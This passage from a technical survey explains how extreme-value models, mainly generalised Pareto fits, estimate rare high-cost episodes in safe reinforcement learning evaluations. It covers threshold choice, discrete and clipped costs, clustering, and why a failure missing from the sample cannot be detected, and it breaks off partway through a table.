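Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2018), in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, measured this balance for normal data. They simulated 10,000 samples at each of three sample sizes n and fitted GPDs above a range of thresholds. They then extrapolated each fit a short way, to the level that one observation in 1.5n exceeds. The table gives the threshold with the lowest root mean squared error.

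| Sample size n | Best threshold (standard deviations from the mean) | Share of observations above it | Expected exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.33 | 63% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 33% | 326 |
| 10,000 | 1.70 | 4.5% | 446 |

With 100 observations from a normal distribution, the best threshold was below the mean, because the precision gained from the extra data outweighed the error from the poorer approximation. EVO, the training algorithm of Gao and colleagues, sets its threshold at the mean cost. But a normal distribution favours low thresholds because it changes smoothly from its centre to its tail. If ordinary and dangerous rollouts have different causes, the ordinary ones provide little information about the tail.

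### Why the fitted shape drifts

Recall that a GPD fitted to normal data has a negative shape at any practical threshold, although the limiting shape is zero. The reason lies in a function called the reciprocal hazard,

r(x) = P(C > x)/f(x),

where f is the density of the costs. For a GPD above u, r(x) = σ + ξ(x − u), a straight line whose slope is the shape. For other distributions r(x) is a curve, and its slope at the threshold acts as a local shape. Belzile and Davison, in their review of threshold selection, credit a 1987 result of Richard Smith: a GPD with this local shape can approximate the excesses better than one with the limiting shape.

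For the standard normal distribution, the local shape is r′(x) = x r(x) − 1, which is roughly −1/x² when x is large. The level exceeded with probability p satisfies x² ≈ 2 log(1/p), so the local shape there is roughly −1/(2 log(1/p)), which approaches zero only logarithmically as p shrinks. It is −0.27 at the 90% quantile, −0.13 at the 99% quantile, and still about −0.04 at the level exceeded by one observation in a million.

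Maximum likelihood uses all the excesses, not just those near the threshold, and its estimates lie closer to the limit. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to 10 million exceedances for the normal distribution and a million for each of the others, to find the best-fitting shapes almost without sampling error.

| Distribution | Shape, threshold at 90% quantile | Shape, threshold at 95% quantile | Shape, threshold at 99% quantile | Limiting shape |
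|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Absolute value of Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Lognormal costs therefore look heavy-tailed at every threshold in the table, although their limiting shape is zero. The fitted shape can be more useful than the limiting one. With the threshold at the 90% quantile, the fitted GPD gives a 99.9% quantile within about 1% of the lognormal's true value, whereas a GPD with shape zero gives one about 41% too low.

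The drift causes more trouble in long extrapolations. The curve fitted to normal data above the 90% quantile has a ceiling about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that level about once in 100 million draws, but the fitted model gives it a probability of zero.

### Stability plots and fixed fractions

Analysts often choose the threshold by eye. The shape parameter ξ of a GPD stays the same when the threshold rises, so its estimate should be roughly constant above a suitable threshold. So should the modified scale, σ_v − ξv, where σ_v is the scale at threshold v. The average excess over v is also linear in v, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). Analysts plot these quantities over a grid of thresholds and pick the lowest threshold above which the estimates look constant or the average excess looks linear.

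Such plots are hard to interpret because neighbouring thresholds share most of their exceedances, so their estimates move together. A flat stretch may therefore reflect shared data rather than a good fit. Belzile and Davison add that a stable shape estimate does not guarantee that the model fits, and they recommend checking the upper tail separately.

The plots are even less informative with small samples. Suppose an analyst with 200 rollouts compares thresholds at the 80% and 90% quantiles, which have 40 and 20 exceedances. If the true shape is 0.1, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 1.1 × √(1/20 − 1/40) ≈ 0.17, so the estimates would have to differ by at least about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. The best-fitting lognormal shape drifts by about 0.02 between those thresholds, and detecting that drift would take nearly 8,000 exceedances of the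 higher threshold.

A simpler rule is to keep a fixed fraction of the sample, such as the highest 10%. But in theory, the number of exceedances should grow with the sample while their share shrinks, and Belzile and Davison call fixed fractions inappropriate for this reason. In one calculation, Troop and colleagues use n^(2/3) exceedances, which is about 17% of 200 observations but less than 5% of 10,000. The suggested minimum of about 20 exceedances also rules out thresholds above the 90% quantile with 200 rollouts and above the 80% quantile with 100.

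### Sequences of tests

Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, replaced visual judgement with a sequence of tests. They were mapping extreme rainfall at hundreds of sites in the western United States, too many to inspect one by one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. List candidate thresholds from lowest to highest, u₁ < u₂ < … .
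2. Fit a GPD to the excesses over each candidate.
3. Compare each fitted curve with its data using the Anderson–Darling statistic, which gives extra weight to both ends of the distribution, and convert the result to a p-value, pᵢ.
4. Find the largest w for which −(1/w) Σ log(1 − pᵢ), summed over the lowest w candidates, is at most a chosen level γ. Reject those w candidates and use the next one up. If no w qualifies, use the lowest candidate.

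Statisticians call the last step ForwardStop. A poor fit tends to give a p-value near zero, which adds almost nothing to the sum, while terms from correct models average one. The running average therefore stays low through bad fits and rises once the fits become acceptable. In a worked example in *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* (2019), with 500 simulated observations and 20 candidate thresholds, the rule rejected the lowest 11 and chose the twelfth.

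ForwardStop is meant to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. The proof requires independent p-values, but the p-values here are dependent because the tests reuse the same exceedances. Belzile and Davison judge the resulting distortion small.

In 2014, Northrop and Coleman proposed a version of the GPD whose shape can change at each candidate threshold. For each candidate, the analyst uses a score test to check whether all the shapes above it are equal. The test requires fitting only the simple model with one shape, and measures how steeply the likelihood would rise if the shapes could differ. Belzile (2023), in *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes*, considers this safer than fitting the full model, whose many parameters make optimisation difficult. In his data on Japanese centenarians, the score tests were compatible with a constant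 shape from age 100, while a stability plot suggested a threshold of 108.

Both approaches accept the GPD when a test fails to reject it, which is weak evidence with only 20 exceedances. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the widest gap between the observed and model distribution functions. With 20 points and a fully specified curve, that gap must reach about 0.29 before the test rejects at the 5% level. Fitting the GPD's two parameters to the same points lowers this critical value, but it also pulls the curve towards the data. Raising the threshold discards data, so a p-value can rise simply because the test has lost power. No goodness-of-fit test can check the curve beyond the highest observed cost, which is where a safety evaluation uses it.

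Low power can be a problem even in much larger samples. Belzile tested an exponential model, which is a GPD with a shape of zero, on 2,489 lifetimes above 108 years. A general goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.86, but he warned that the test might have low power. A direct comparison with the Gompertz model, in which the risk of death keeps rising with age, rejected the exponential model with a p-value of 0.0002.

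### How the methods compare

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods and tested many of them in simulations. In one study, they ran 18 automatic procedures on 16 distributions, using samples of 2,000 to estimate the 99.9% quantile. The candidate thresholds ranged from the 80% to the 98% quantile. They compared the procedures with an oracle, which uses the true value to pick the threshold that gives the closest estimate.

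The oracle's threshold was usually between the 87% and 90% quantiles, while many of the procedures most often chose the 80% quantile, the lowest allowed. Their median errors were 1.6 to 2.0 times the oracle's for exponential data, and 3.5 to 4.7 times for a distribution whose shape parameter jumps from −0.5 to 0.25 at its 90% quantile. No procedure was best in every case.

A low threshold was often a reasonable choice. One procedure automates the average-excess plot by fitting weighted straight lines to it. Belzile and Davison describe its weighting scheme as wholly inadequate, but the procedure's errors were among the smallest for several smooth distributions. This is probably because it tends to choose low thresholds and so keeps more data.

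The Anderson–Darling tests did not clearly outperform the other methods, although simulations by Bader and colleagues had favoured them. Rounding the data also changed how often they selected the lowest threshold by about 57 percentage points on average. The software calibrates the tests on unrounded data, so whole-number episode costs would need a different calibration. These simulations used at least 1,000 observations, at least five times as many as the 200 rollouts in the earlier examples.

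On real data, the methods often disagree. The table shows four maximum likelihood fits to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova in Italy.

| How the method chose the threshold | Threshold (mm) | Exceedances | Shape | Estimated 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match between fitted and observed quantiles | 13.6 | 663 | 0.08 | 109.5 |
| The same, with more weight on the highest quantiles | 22.5 | 332 | 0.12 | 114.8 |
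| Closest match of L-moments | 37.9 | 100 | 0.24 | 124.6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 53.1 | 34 | 0.09 | 117.4 |

The 100-year level varies by only 14% across the four thresholds, although the number of exceedances varies by a factor of nearly 20. This counts in favour of tail fitting, because an analyst who needed only that level could have used any of the four. The choice of threshold matters more for rarer events. Calculated from the fits in the table, the chance of a day above 200 mm in any one summer is about 1 in 5,000 with the lowest threshold and about 1 in 600 with the threshold of 37.9 mm. Methods based mostly on the Hill estimator gave 100-year levels that varied much more, from 48 to 348 mm.

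A dataset closer in size to a safety evaluation contains 154 high flows of the River Nidd in Yorkshire. Several automatic methods for choosing the threshold kept only 20 of them, and several others kept 149. Belzile and Davison argue that there is usually no correct threshold, because most distributions change gradually from their bulk to their tail.

### Correcting the bias of a low threshold

Troop and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it, instead of looking for a threshold with no bias. They assume that A, the gap between the local shape and its limit, shrinks roughly as a power ρ of 1/P(C > u), where ρ is zero or negative. The closer ρ is to zero, the more slowly the tail approaches a GPD.

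After fitting by maximum likelihood, they estimate A and ρ from the sample and adjust the shape and scale:

corrected ξ = ξ̂ − A(1 + ξ̂)/[(1 − ρ)(1 + ξ̂ − ρ)],

corrected σ = σ̂{1 + Aρ/[(1 − ρ)(1 + ξ̂ − ρ)]}.

They put the corrected values into the CVaR formula, then subtract an estimate of the error that remains because the tail is not exactly a GPD. The resulting estimator is asymptotically unbiased under several assumptions. The costs must be independent and continuous, with a limiting shape parameter between 0 and 1, which excludes costs with a ceiling or an exponential tail. The proof also assumes that two sources of error are asymptotically independent, and they leave proving this to future work.

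The method was tested on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, using 1,000 samples of 50,000 observations from each and subsamples of 5,000 or more. The target was the CVaR of the worst 0.2%. Both GPD methods chose the threshold with the ordered tests of Bader and colleagues. The table shows five of the distributions at the full sample size. The last column gives the share of the corrected method's nominal 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

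| Distribution | Limiting shape | True CVaR | Error, corrected GPD | Error, ordinary GPD | Error, averaging the worst 0.2% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr(0.38, 4) | 0.67 | 124.9 | 48.6 | 134.2 | 64.0 | 73% |
| Burr(0.5, 3) | 0.67 | 166.2 | 47.7 | 121.2 | 124.7 | 87% |
| Burr(2, 0.75) | 0.67 | 189.0 | 17.5 | 22.3 | 88.5 | 94% |
| Fréchet(2) | 0.50 | 44.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 94% |
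| Half-t(2.5) | 0.40 | 23.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 94% |

The corrected method had the lowest root mean squared error for all 15 distributions at this sample size. On Burr(2, 0.75), its error was about a fifth of that from averaging. Ordinary GPD fitting also had a lower error than averaging in every row except the first.

Burr(0.38, 4) has a ρ of −0.25, so its tail approaches a GPD slowly. The ordinary fit overestimated the CVaR by 89% on average. The correction overcompensated and underestimated it by 28%, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation. The tests also chose a high threshold, at the 96% quantile on average, and Troop and colleagues blame the resulting variance for the poor coverage.

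The correction depends on a good estimate of ρ, and Belzile and Davison find such estimates far too noisy to be useful in most cases. They report that methods that fix ρ at a negative value or avoid it are more stable. The smallest samples in the CVaR experiments contained 5,000 observations, 25 times as many as 200 rollouts, and even at that size the corrected method occasionally lost its advantage.

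### Adding a parameter to the GPD

Papastathopoulos and Tawn change the model so that it can fit above a lower threshold. They propose three extended GPDs, each with an extra parameter κ > 0. The simplest raises the GPD's distribution function to the power κ:

G(y) = [1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)]^κ.

Setting κ = 1 gives the ordinary GPD. Other values change the curve near the threshold but not its limiting shape, because far into the tail 1 − G(y) is approximately κ times the GPD's tail probability. The method therefore assumes that the tail still has a GPD limit and that one parameter can describe the departure from it at lower costs. An analyst can also use κ to choose the threshold, raising the threshold until the estimate of κ no longer differs significantly from 1.

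In the normal simulations described at the start of this section, the extended models had a lower minimum error than the GPD at all three sample sizes. The gain was greatest with 100 observations, where the extended model did best when fitted to nearly the whole sample. But each model reached its minimum error at its own best threshold, which an analyst with a single sample would not know. For the River Nidd, GPD estimates of extreme flows varied irregularly with the threshold, while those from an extended model declined gradually.

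The more stable estimates are also less precise, because estimates of κ and ξ are strongly correlated. In a study of liver measurements from 606 patients, Papastathopoulos and Tawn fitted an extended model to the highest 70% of values and a GPD to the highest 30%. The standard error of the shape was 0.05 for the extended model and 0.04 for the GPD, even though the extended model used more data. Belzile and Davison found that extended models gave nearly the same estimates of 100-year rainfall for Padova as the GPD, but with somewhat higher upper confidence limits. They doubt that the added uncertainty is worthwhile.

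### Refitting at every training update

For a single evaluation, an analyst can choose the threshold by inspecting the plots. A training algorithm that refits the tail after every update has to choose it automatically, and a small change in the data can then move the threshold a long way.

Take an invented case with 200 rollouts per update, five candidate thresholds and γ = 0.1. Between two updates, only the first p-value changes.

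| Candidate threshold | Exceedances | p-value, first update | Running average | p-value, second update | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% quantile | 60 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.151 |
| 75% quantile | 50 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.106 |
| 80% quantile | 40 | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.10 | 0.106 |
| 85% quantile | 30 | 0.12 | 0.079 | 0.12 | 0.111 |
| 90% quantile | 20 | 0.30 | 0.134 | 0.30 | 0.161 |

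At the first update, ForwardStop rejects the lowest four candidates and selects the 90% quantile. At the second, every running average is above 0.1, so it rejects none of the candidates and selects the 70% quantile.

Suppose the fit above the 90% quantile is the earlier one, with u = 20, ξ = 0.1 and σ = 5, which gives a probability of about 1 in 1,100 that an episode costs more than 50. Suppose also that the fit above the 70% quantile has u = 12, ξ = −0.1 and σ = 7, which gives about 1 in 8,400. The second fit predicts about 18 rollouts with a cost above 20, close to the 20 observed, so the two fits nearly agree within the data. Their shape parameters differ by about one standard error of the difference. Switching from the first fit to the second therefore lowers the estimated risk by a factor of more than seven, and changes any penalty based on it, although the policy may have barely changed.

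The safeguards in Troop and colleagues' algorithm can cause another jump in the estimate. The algorithm discards every fit whose shape parameter ξ is above 0.9 and, if none remains, averages the worst observed costs instead. If ξ is just below 0.9, the fit is kept, and dividing by 1 − ξ in the CVaR formula multiplies part of the estimate by almost ten. With samples of 5,000, at most 4 runs in 1,000 used the fallback, but smaller samples would probably trigger it more often.

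Keeping a fixed number of exceedances prevents jumps between candidate thresholds, but the estimate keeps whatever bias the resulting threshold has. Another option is to average the estimates over several thresholds. A Bayesian version, which weights each threshold by how well its fit predicts held-out observations, was competitive in all the scenarios that Belzile and Davison simulated, but it takes much more computation. For related data series, they suggest choosing similar thresholds and smoothing across the series. The same approach could suit successive training updates, since the policy usually changes only a little between them.

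## How rollout costs depart from the theory's assumptions

The methods described so far assume that observed costs are independent draws from one continuous distribution whose tail thins out smoothly. Rollout costs can break each of these assumptions. Most of the resulting problems can be at least partly corrected, but there is no correction for a failure that never appears in the sample.

### Whole-number costs

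Episode costs in Safety-Gymnasium count unsafe steps or broken rules, so they are whole numbers and many rollouts have the same cost.

The limit theorem does not cover many costs that are counts. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, point out that an unbounded whole-number cost can have a GPD limit only if P(C > u + 1)/P(C > u) approaches one as u rises. This means that, far into the tail, a cost that exceeds u must almost always exceed u + 1 as well. Geometric, Poisson and negative binomial counts all fail this condition.

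Ties also disrupt the fitting. If the analyst keeps costs equal to the threshold, as Hitz and colleagues do, some excesses are exactly zero. The GPD density at zero is 1/σ, so shrinking the scale σ raises the density of those observations without limit. With m zeros among k excesses, the likelihood is unbounded when the shape ξ exceeds k/m − 1, and the search for a maximum can move towards a scale of zero and a very large shape.

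Hitz and colleagues measured how much rounding harms tail fitting, using 500 samples of 8,000 values each from a heavy-tailed distribution, rounded down to whole numbers. About 700 values in each sample reached the threshold of 2. The target was an event with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

| Model | Data | Mean estimate (per 10,000) | Mean shape (true value 0.5) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
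|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD | unrounded | 1.0 | 0.49 | 87% |
| Discrete GPD | rounded | 1.0 | 0.49 | 86% |
| GPD, half a unit added to each excess | rounded | 0.4 | 0.37 | 20% |
| GPD, no adjustment | rounded | 79.3 | 8.27 | 83% |

The unadjusted fit gave an estimate about 80 times too high, and the usual half-unit correction gave one 60% too low. Keeping only costs strictly above a whole-number threshold removes the zero excesses, but it amounts to adding a full unit to each excess, which probably lowers the shape parameter further.

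The discrete GPD in the table treats each count as a continuous cost rounded down. If Ḡ(y) is the probability that a GPD excess is above y, the probability of an excess of exactly j units is Ḡ(j) − Ḡ(j + 1). The discrete model has the same two parameters as the continuous GPD and can be fitted by maximum likelihood. In this simulation, rounding barely reduced its accuracy.

The choice of repair matters most when the scale is small. For the frequencies of common English words, with a scale of about 22, the discrete GPD and the half-unit correction both gave a shape of 0.88. For the lengths of long French words, with a scale of about 1.4, the discrete GPD gave 0.02 and the half-unit correction gave −0.04, which wrongly implies a maximum word length. Navigation policies whose worst episodes have costs in the hundreds probably resemble the word-frequency case. A policy such as SAC-Lagrangian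 on Ant, whose worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 6.1, is closer to the word-length case.

Ties also make the threshold harder to choose, as *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) notes. When costs are low, raising the threshold by one unit can remove a large share of the exceedances.

### Ceilings and clipped costs

In the speed-limit tasks, a 1,000-step episode has a maximum cost of 1,000, but the limit theorem describes only costs close to that maximum. Costs far below it can look heavy-tailed, and the fit then gives some probability to costs above 1,000, which are impossible.

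Ignoring a known cap on costs hardly affects the estimated probability of exceeding a budget of 25, but it can greatly inflate the estimated CVaR. For example, if the fitted tail has a threshold of 200, a scale of 100 and a shape of 0.8, costs above the threshold average 700 under the model. Capping every cost at 1,000 lowers this average to about 397. Applying the cap is simple and needs no extra data.

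Clipping costs at the budget causes a more serious problem. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode cost by the budget and caps the result at one, so a small violation and a huge one have the same value. The clipped costs have one atom at zero and another at the budget, which the method handles separately from the costs in between. A GPD has no atoms, so if an analyst fits one to clipped costs, the tied values at the top pull the curve towards an upper limit at the budget, and the estimated probability of a violation can fall towards zero even when violations are common.

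The best fix is to store the unclipped cost. If only clipped costs were saved, the analyst can use a censored likelihood, in which each clipped rollout contributes the probability of a cost at or above the budget instead of a density. Hitz and colleagues did the same with American birth records, whose last category was "quintuplets or more". Their censored discrete GPD described the counts better than a Poisson or negative binomial model. But censored data contain no direct information about how far costs exceed the budget, so that part of the estimate depends entirely on the model.

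The atom at zero is less harmful, because zero costs lie below any positive threshold and affect only k/n, the fraction of rollouts above it. But they leave fewer positive costs for fitting the tail. If 95% of 200 rollouts have zero cost, the 90% quantile is zero, and a rule that keeps the highest 10% sets the threshold there. The tail is then fitted to all ten positive costs, including the small ones.

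Few useful costs may remain for a tail fit. On a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, one of Tetteh and Fleming's policies stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its worst ten episodes had an average cost of 116.2. The six violations must therefore have averaged at least 177, and a tail fit above the budget could have used only those six costs.

*Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data* (2025) builds on the extended GPD of Papastathopoulos and Tawn to describe zeros, ordinary counts and a heavy tail in one model. This avoids a sharp threshold, but low costs then influence the estimated tail.

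Chemingui and colleagues also list termination rules among the causes of irregular cost distributions. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, a serious failure may have a low cost because few steps are left for cost to accumulate, and no tail model can correct for this.

### Rollouts that fail together

Standard errors for a tail fit assume independent costs. An evaluation can come close to independence by running a fixed policy on a new layout each time, as Tetteh and Fleming do. Costs become dependent if several rollouts share a layout, or if a simulator fault persists between episodes. The dependence is much stronger when the analyst fits the tail to single steps, because a robot inside a hazard at one step is usually still there at the next.

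The extremal index, θ, measures how strongly extremes cluster. It lies between zero and one, and for a long series of n costs with a stable distribution F,

P(no cost exceeds x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

when x is high. A value of one means that extremes do not cluster. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) interprets θ as the reciprocal of the expected cluster size, and describes a simple estimate: the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances.

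Suppose the 20 exceedances from 200 rollouts come from only five layouts, four from each. The estimated θ is 5/20 = 0.25. If costs on the same layout are nearly identical, the 20 exceedances carry about as much information as five independent ones. For a shape of 0.1, the standard error of the estimate then rises from 0.25 to about 0.49. The shape estimate need not be biased, but an analyst who ignores the clusters will report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

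Clustering also changes the chance of seeing any violation over many rollouts. If the violation probability is 1 in 1,000 per rollout, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent rollouts is about 63%. With θ = 0.25, that chance falls to about 22%, but the expected number of violations is still one, so violations tend to occur several at a time.

A common fix is to keep only the highest cost in each cluster and fit the GPD to those maxima. Five R packages listed in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) do this with an estimated extremal index. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) reports that this declustering works well for climate data, where the remaining extremes often have an extremal index close to one.

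However, Fawcett and Walshaw's *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes* found in simulations that the usual peaks-over-threshold practice can seriously bias both the parameters and the estimated extreme levels. The alternative is to fit all the exceedances and widen the standard errors to allow for dependence. This suits rollouts better, because the experimenter knows which ones share a layout and can resample whole layouts to calculate an interval. Using a new layout for every rollout avoids the problem.

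### Old rollouts from old policies

The theorem that Gao and colleagues cite for EVO also requires identically distributed costs. During training, the policy changes at every update, so rollouts pooled from several updates come from several distributions. The older rollouts make the current policy's cost tail look too heavy if the policy is becoming safer, and too light if it is becoming more dangerous.

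Importance weighting can correct for this in principle. Let π₀ be the old policy that produced a rollout and π the current one. The weight of the rollout is the product, over all its steps, of the current policy's probability of the chosen action divided by the old policy's:

w = ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ),

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the action at step t. The environment's own probabilities cancel, so nobody needs to know them. The tail under the current policy is then

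P_π(C > x) = E_π₀[w × 1{C > x}],

where the indicator 1{C > x} is one if the cost exceeds x and zero otherwise. To fit a GPD, the analyst multiplies each excess's term in the log-likelihood by its weight. The costs themselves do not change, whereas EVO multiplies the old cost values by a policy ratio.

The formula is exact, but its variance can be enormous because the weight is a product over a whole episode. Suppose both policies draw one number per step from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means always differ by δ standard deviations. Over T steps,

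E_π₀[w²] = exp(Tδ²),

and n old rollouts are worth roughly n/exp(Tδ²) new ones. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, 200 old rollouts are worth about 16, which would contain one or two exceedances of a 90% quantile. With δ = 0.1, the mean squared weight is about 22,000, and a single rollout can dominate the estimate. Capping the weights reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. Weighting also cannot provide information about actions that the old policy never took.

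Another approach is to model the change. *EVIboost for the Estimation of Extreme Value Index under Heterogeneous Extremes* (2022) describes earlier work on observations that are independent but not identically distributed. If all the observations have the same shape, a variant of the Hill estimator behaves much like the ordinary estimator on identically distributed data. The problem becomes much more complicated if each observation can have its own shape.

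Hitz and colleagues modeled the number of tornadoes in each of 435 severe American outbreaks between 1965 and 2015, using a shared shape parameter. Letting the scale change linearly with time significantly improved the fit. A similar model could let the scale change with the update number during training. But it would have to estimate another parameter from an already small set of exceedances, and a policy can change more abruptly than a weather record usually does.

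### Do near misses predict crashes?

Extrapolation also assumes that high costs and even higher costs have similar causes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as an implicit assumption that the process is smooth enough to extend to unobserved levels. Road-safety researchers have tested the assumption by fitting extreme-value models to near misses and comparing the predictions with recorded crashes. They often measure near misses by time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speeds, and is zero in a crash.

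Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud's *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies* uses data from 100 instrumented cars that about 250 people drove for roughly a year. Of 384 near misses relevant to rear-end crashes, 29 had radar signals good enough to calculate the time to collision. An extreme-value distribution fitted to those 29 gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.09 for the expected number of crashes, far below the 14 crashes the cars actually had.

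This may be because all but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-start traffic, while all the usable near misses happened at higher speeds. The model had extrapolated from one kind of event to another, and its narrow interval did not account for that. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) reports that two extreme-value methods found a severe discrepancy in the same data.

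Other tests came closer. Jonasson and colleagues describe a fit to 117 drives along a short stretch of an American highway, which predicted 12 road departures a year. The road averaged 1.8 road-departure crashes a year, but a car can leave the road without crashing, so the figures may be compatible.

Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, analysed 250,000 km of human driving and estimated rear-end collision rates that were credible when compared with crash statistics. Measuring closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave better results than measuring closeness to the collision itself. The results also depended on the threshold. With one that kept only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers.

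Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the method on simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five separate hours of traffic at each junction, using a simulator trained on human driving. They then fitted GPDs to the near misses, either to each hour separately, averaging the predictions, or once to all five hours pooled. The table shows yearly crashes at four of the junctions.

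| Junction | Recorded crashes (95% interval) | Average of separate fits | Pooled fit | Simulated crashes, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

The average of separate fits fell within the interval at all five junctions. Its mean error was 0.61 crashes a year, compared with 1.13 for predicting zero crashes everywhere. Tail fitting also did far better than counting the simulator's own crashes, which gave 1,752 a year at junction c from a single crash in five simulated hours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulator was trained on too few real crashes to imitate them, although its near misses were realistic.

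The evidence is still limited, and the intervals are wide because each junction had only a few crashes in three years. Pooling reduced the mean error slightly, to 0.56, but only three of the five predictions then fell within their intervals. At junction b, the two ways of using the same simulated hours gave predictions that differed by a factor of more than 100.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simulator with fixed driving rules and default settings. Its shortest times to collision fell into several separate groups. The fitted shape parameter was below −1 at four junctions, which made those estimates invalid, and the prediction at the fifth was zero. A GPD density with a shape parameter above −1 always falls as the excess grows, so it cannot reproduce a second group of high values.

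Episode costs can have the same pattern. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's evaluations, a SAC-Lagrangian policy controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and its 200 episodes split into a low-cost group and a high-cost group. Eighty-five episodes cost more than ten times the budget. Because the high-cost group is well represented in the data, an analyst can estimate its frequency by counting and model its costs separately.

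### A failure missing from the sample

Now suppose the high-cost group is so rare that the evaluation misses it. A policy has a separate fault, such as a controller that locks up, which occurs independently in one rollout in 1,000 and produces a cost of 300. The chance that 200 rollouts contain no such failure is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Suppose the other rollouts follow the model from the earlier example exactly, with 10% of costs above 20, a shape of 0.1 and a scale of 5. Even if the analyst estimates these values perfectly, the fitted tail describes only these ordinary rollouts.

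| Cost level | Probability from the fitted tail | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 520 |
| Above 200 | about 1 in 42 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The estimate is too low by a factor of about two for a cost above 50 and about 42,000 for a cost above 200. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect this error, because the model is correct for every cost in the sample. Narrower confidence intervals would not help either, since they would only describe the ordinary rollouts more precisely.

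In about 16% of evaluations, the failure appears exactly once. The fit then has one excess of 280 alongside about 20 much smaller ones. A single GPD can fit the large excess only with a heavier tail, which spreads probability over a wide range of costs that the policy almost never produces. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether one rare rollout is in the sample.

If the failure does not appear in the 200 rollouts, their costs have exactly the same distribution as 200 costs from a policy without the fault, so no statistical method can use those costs to distinguish the two policies. More rollouts would help, but an evaluator would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The evaluator could instead use other information, such as knowledge of how the controller works or tests designed to make it lock up.

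## From estimation error to a wrong safety decision

Take the invented evaluation with 200 rollouts, a threshold of 20, 20 exceedances, a fitted shape of 0.1 and a fitted scale of 5. Suppose that the budget is 60, that no rollout has exceeded it, and that the evaluator approves a policy if its estimated probability of a violation is at most 1 in 1,000. The fitted tail gives

P(C > 60) ≈ 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 40/5)^(−10) = 0.1 × 1.8^(−10) ≈ 2.8 in 10,000,

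so the policy passes.

The standard error of the shape is about 0.25, and the scale tends to be underestimated when the shape is overestimated, and vice versa. The variances given earlier imply that the scale falls by about σ/(1 + ξ) ≈ 4.5 for each unit increase in the shape. If the shape is one standard error higher, at 0.35, the scale is 3.9 and the estimate is 1.2 in 1,000, so the policy fails. (Holding σ(1 + ξ) constant, as in the earlier table, gives 1.4 in 1,000.) If the shape is one standard error lower, at −0.15, the scale is 6.1, the model has a ceiling of 62, and the estimate is about 1 in 15 billion.

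The verdict changes at a shape of about 0.29, only three quarters of a standard error above the estimate. If the true shape were 0.29, the estimate would be 0.1 or lower about a quarter of the time. The downward bias in small samples makes such low estimates even more common. If the estimate stayed the same, an evaluator would need about 130 exceedances, or 1,300 rollouts, for the 95% interval to exclude 0.29.

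### Why the error grows with distance

Write z = (x − u)/σ for the distance extrapolated, in units of the scale. The logarithm of the estimated probability is log(k/n) − (1/ξ)log(1 + ξz), and its derivative with respect to the shape is

(1/ξ²)log(1 + ξz) − z/[ξ(1 + ξz)].

When ξz is small, this is close to z²/2, so doubling the distance z roughly quadruples the effect of an error in the shape parameter. Further out in a heavy tail, the effect keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of z.

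At the budget of 60, z = 8 and the derivative is 14.3. The accompanying fall in the scale offsets 4.0 of that, leaving 10.3, so an error of 0.01 in the shape changes the estimated probability by about 10%.

Ahn and colleagues use an equivalent expansion. If p is the probability that an exceedance passes x, the relative error in the estimate of p is approximately

[log(1/p) − (1 − p^ξ)/ξ] × (relative error in ξ) + [(1 − p^ξ)/ξ] × (relative error in σ).

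When the shape ξ is positive, the coefficient on the scale never exceeds 1/ξ, but the coefficient on the shape grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. The table applies the same one-standard-error shift at four cost levels.

| Cost level | Shape −0.15, scale 6.1 | Shape 0.10, scale 5.0 (the estimate) | Shape 0.35, scale 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
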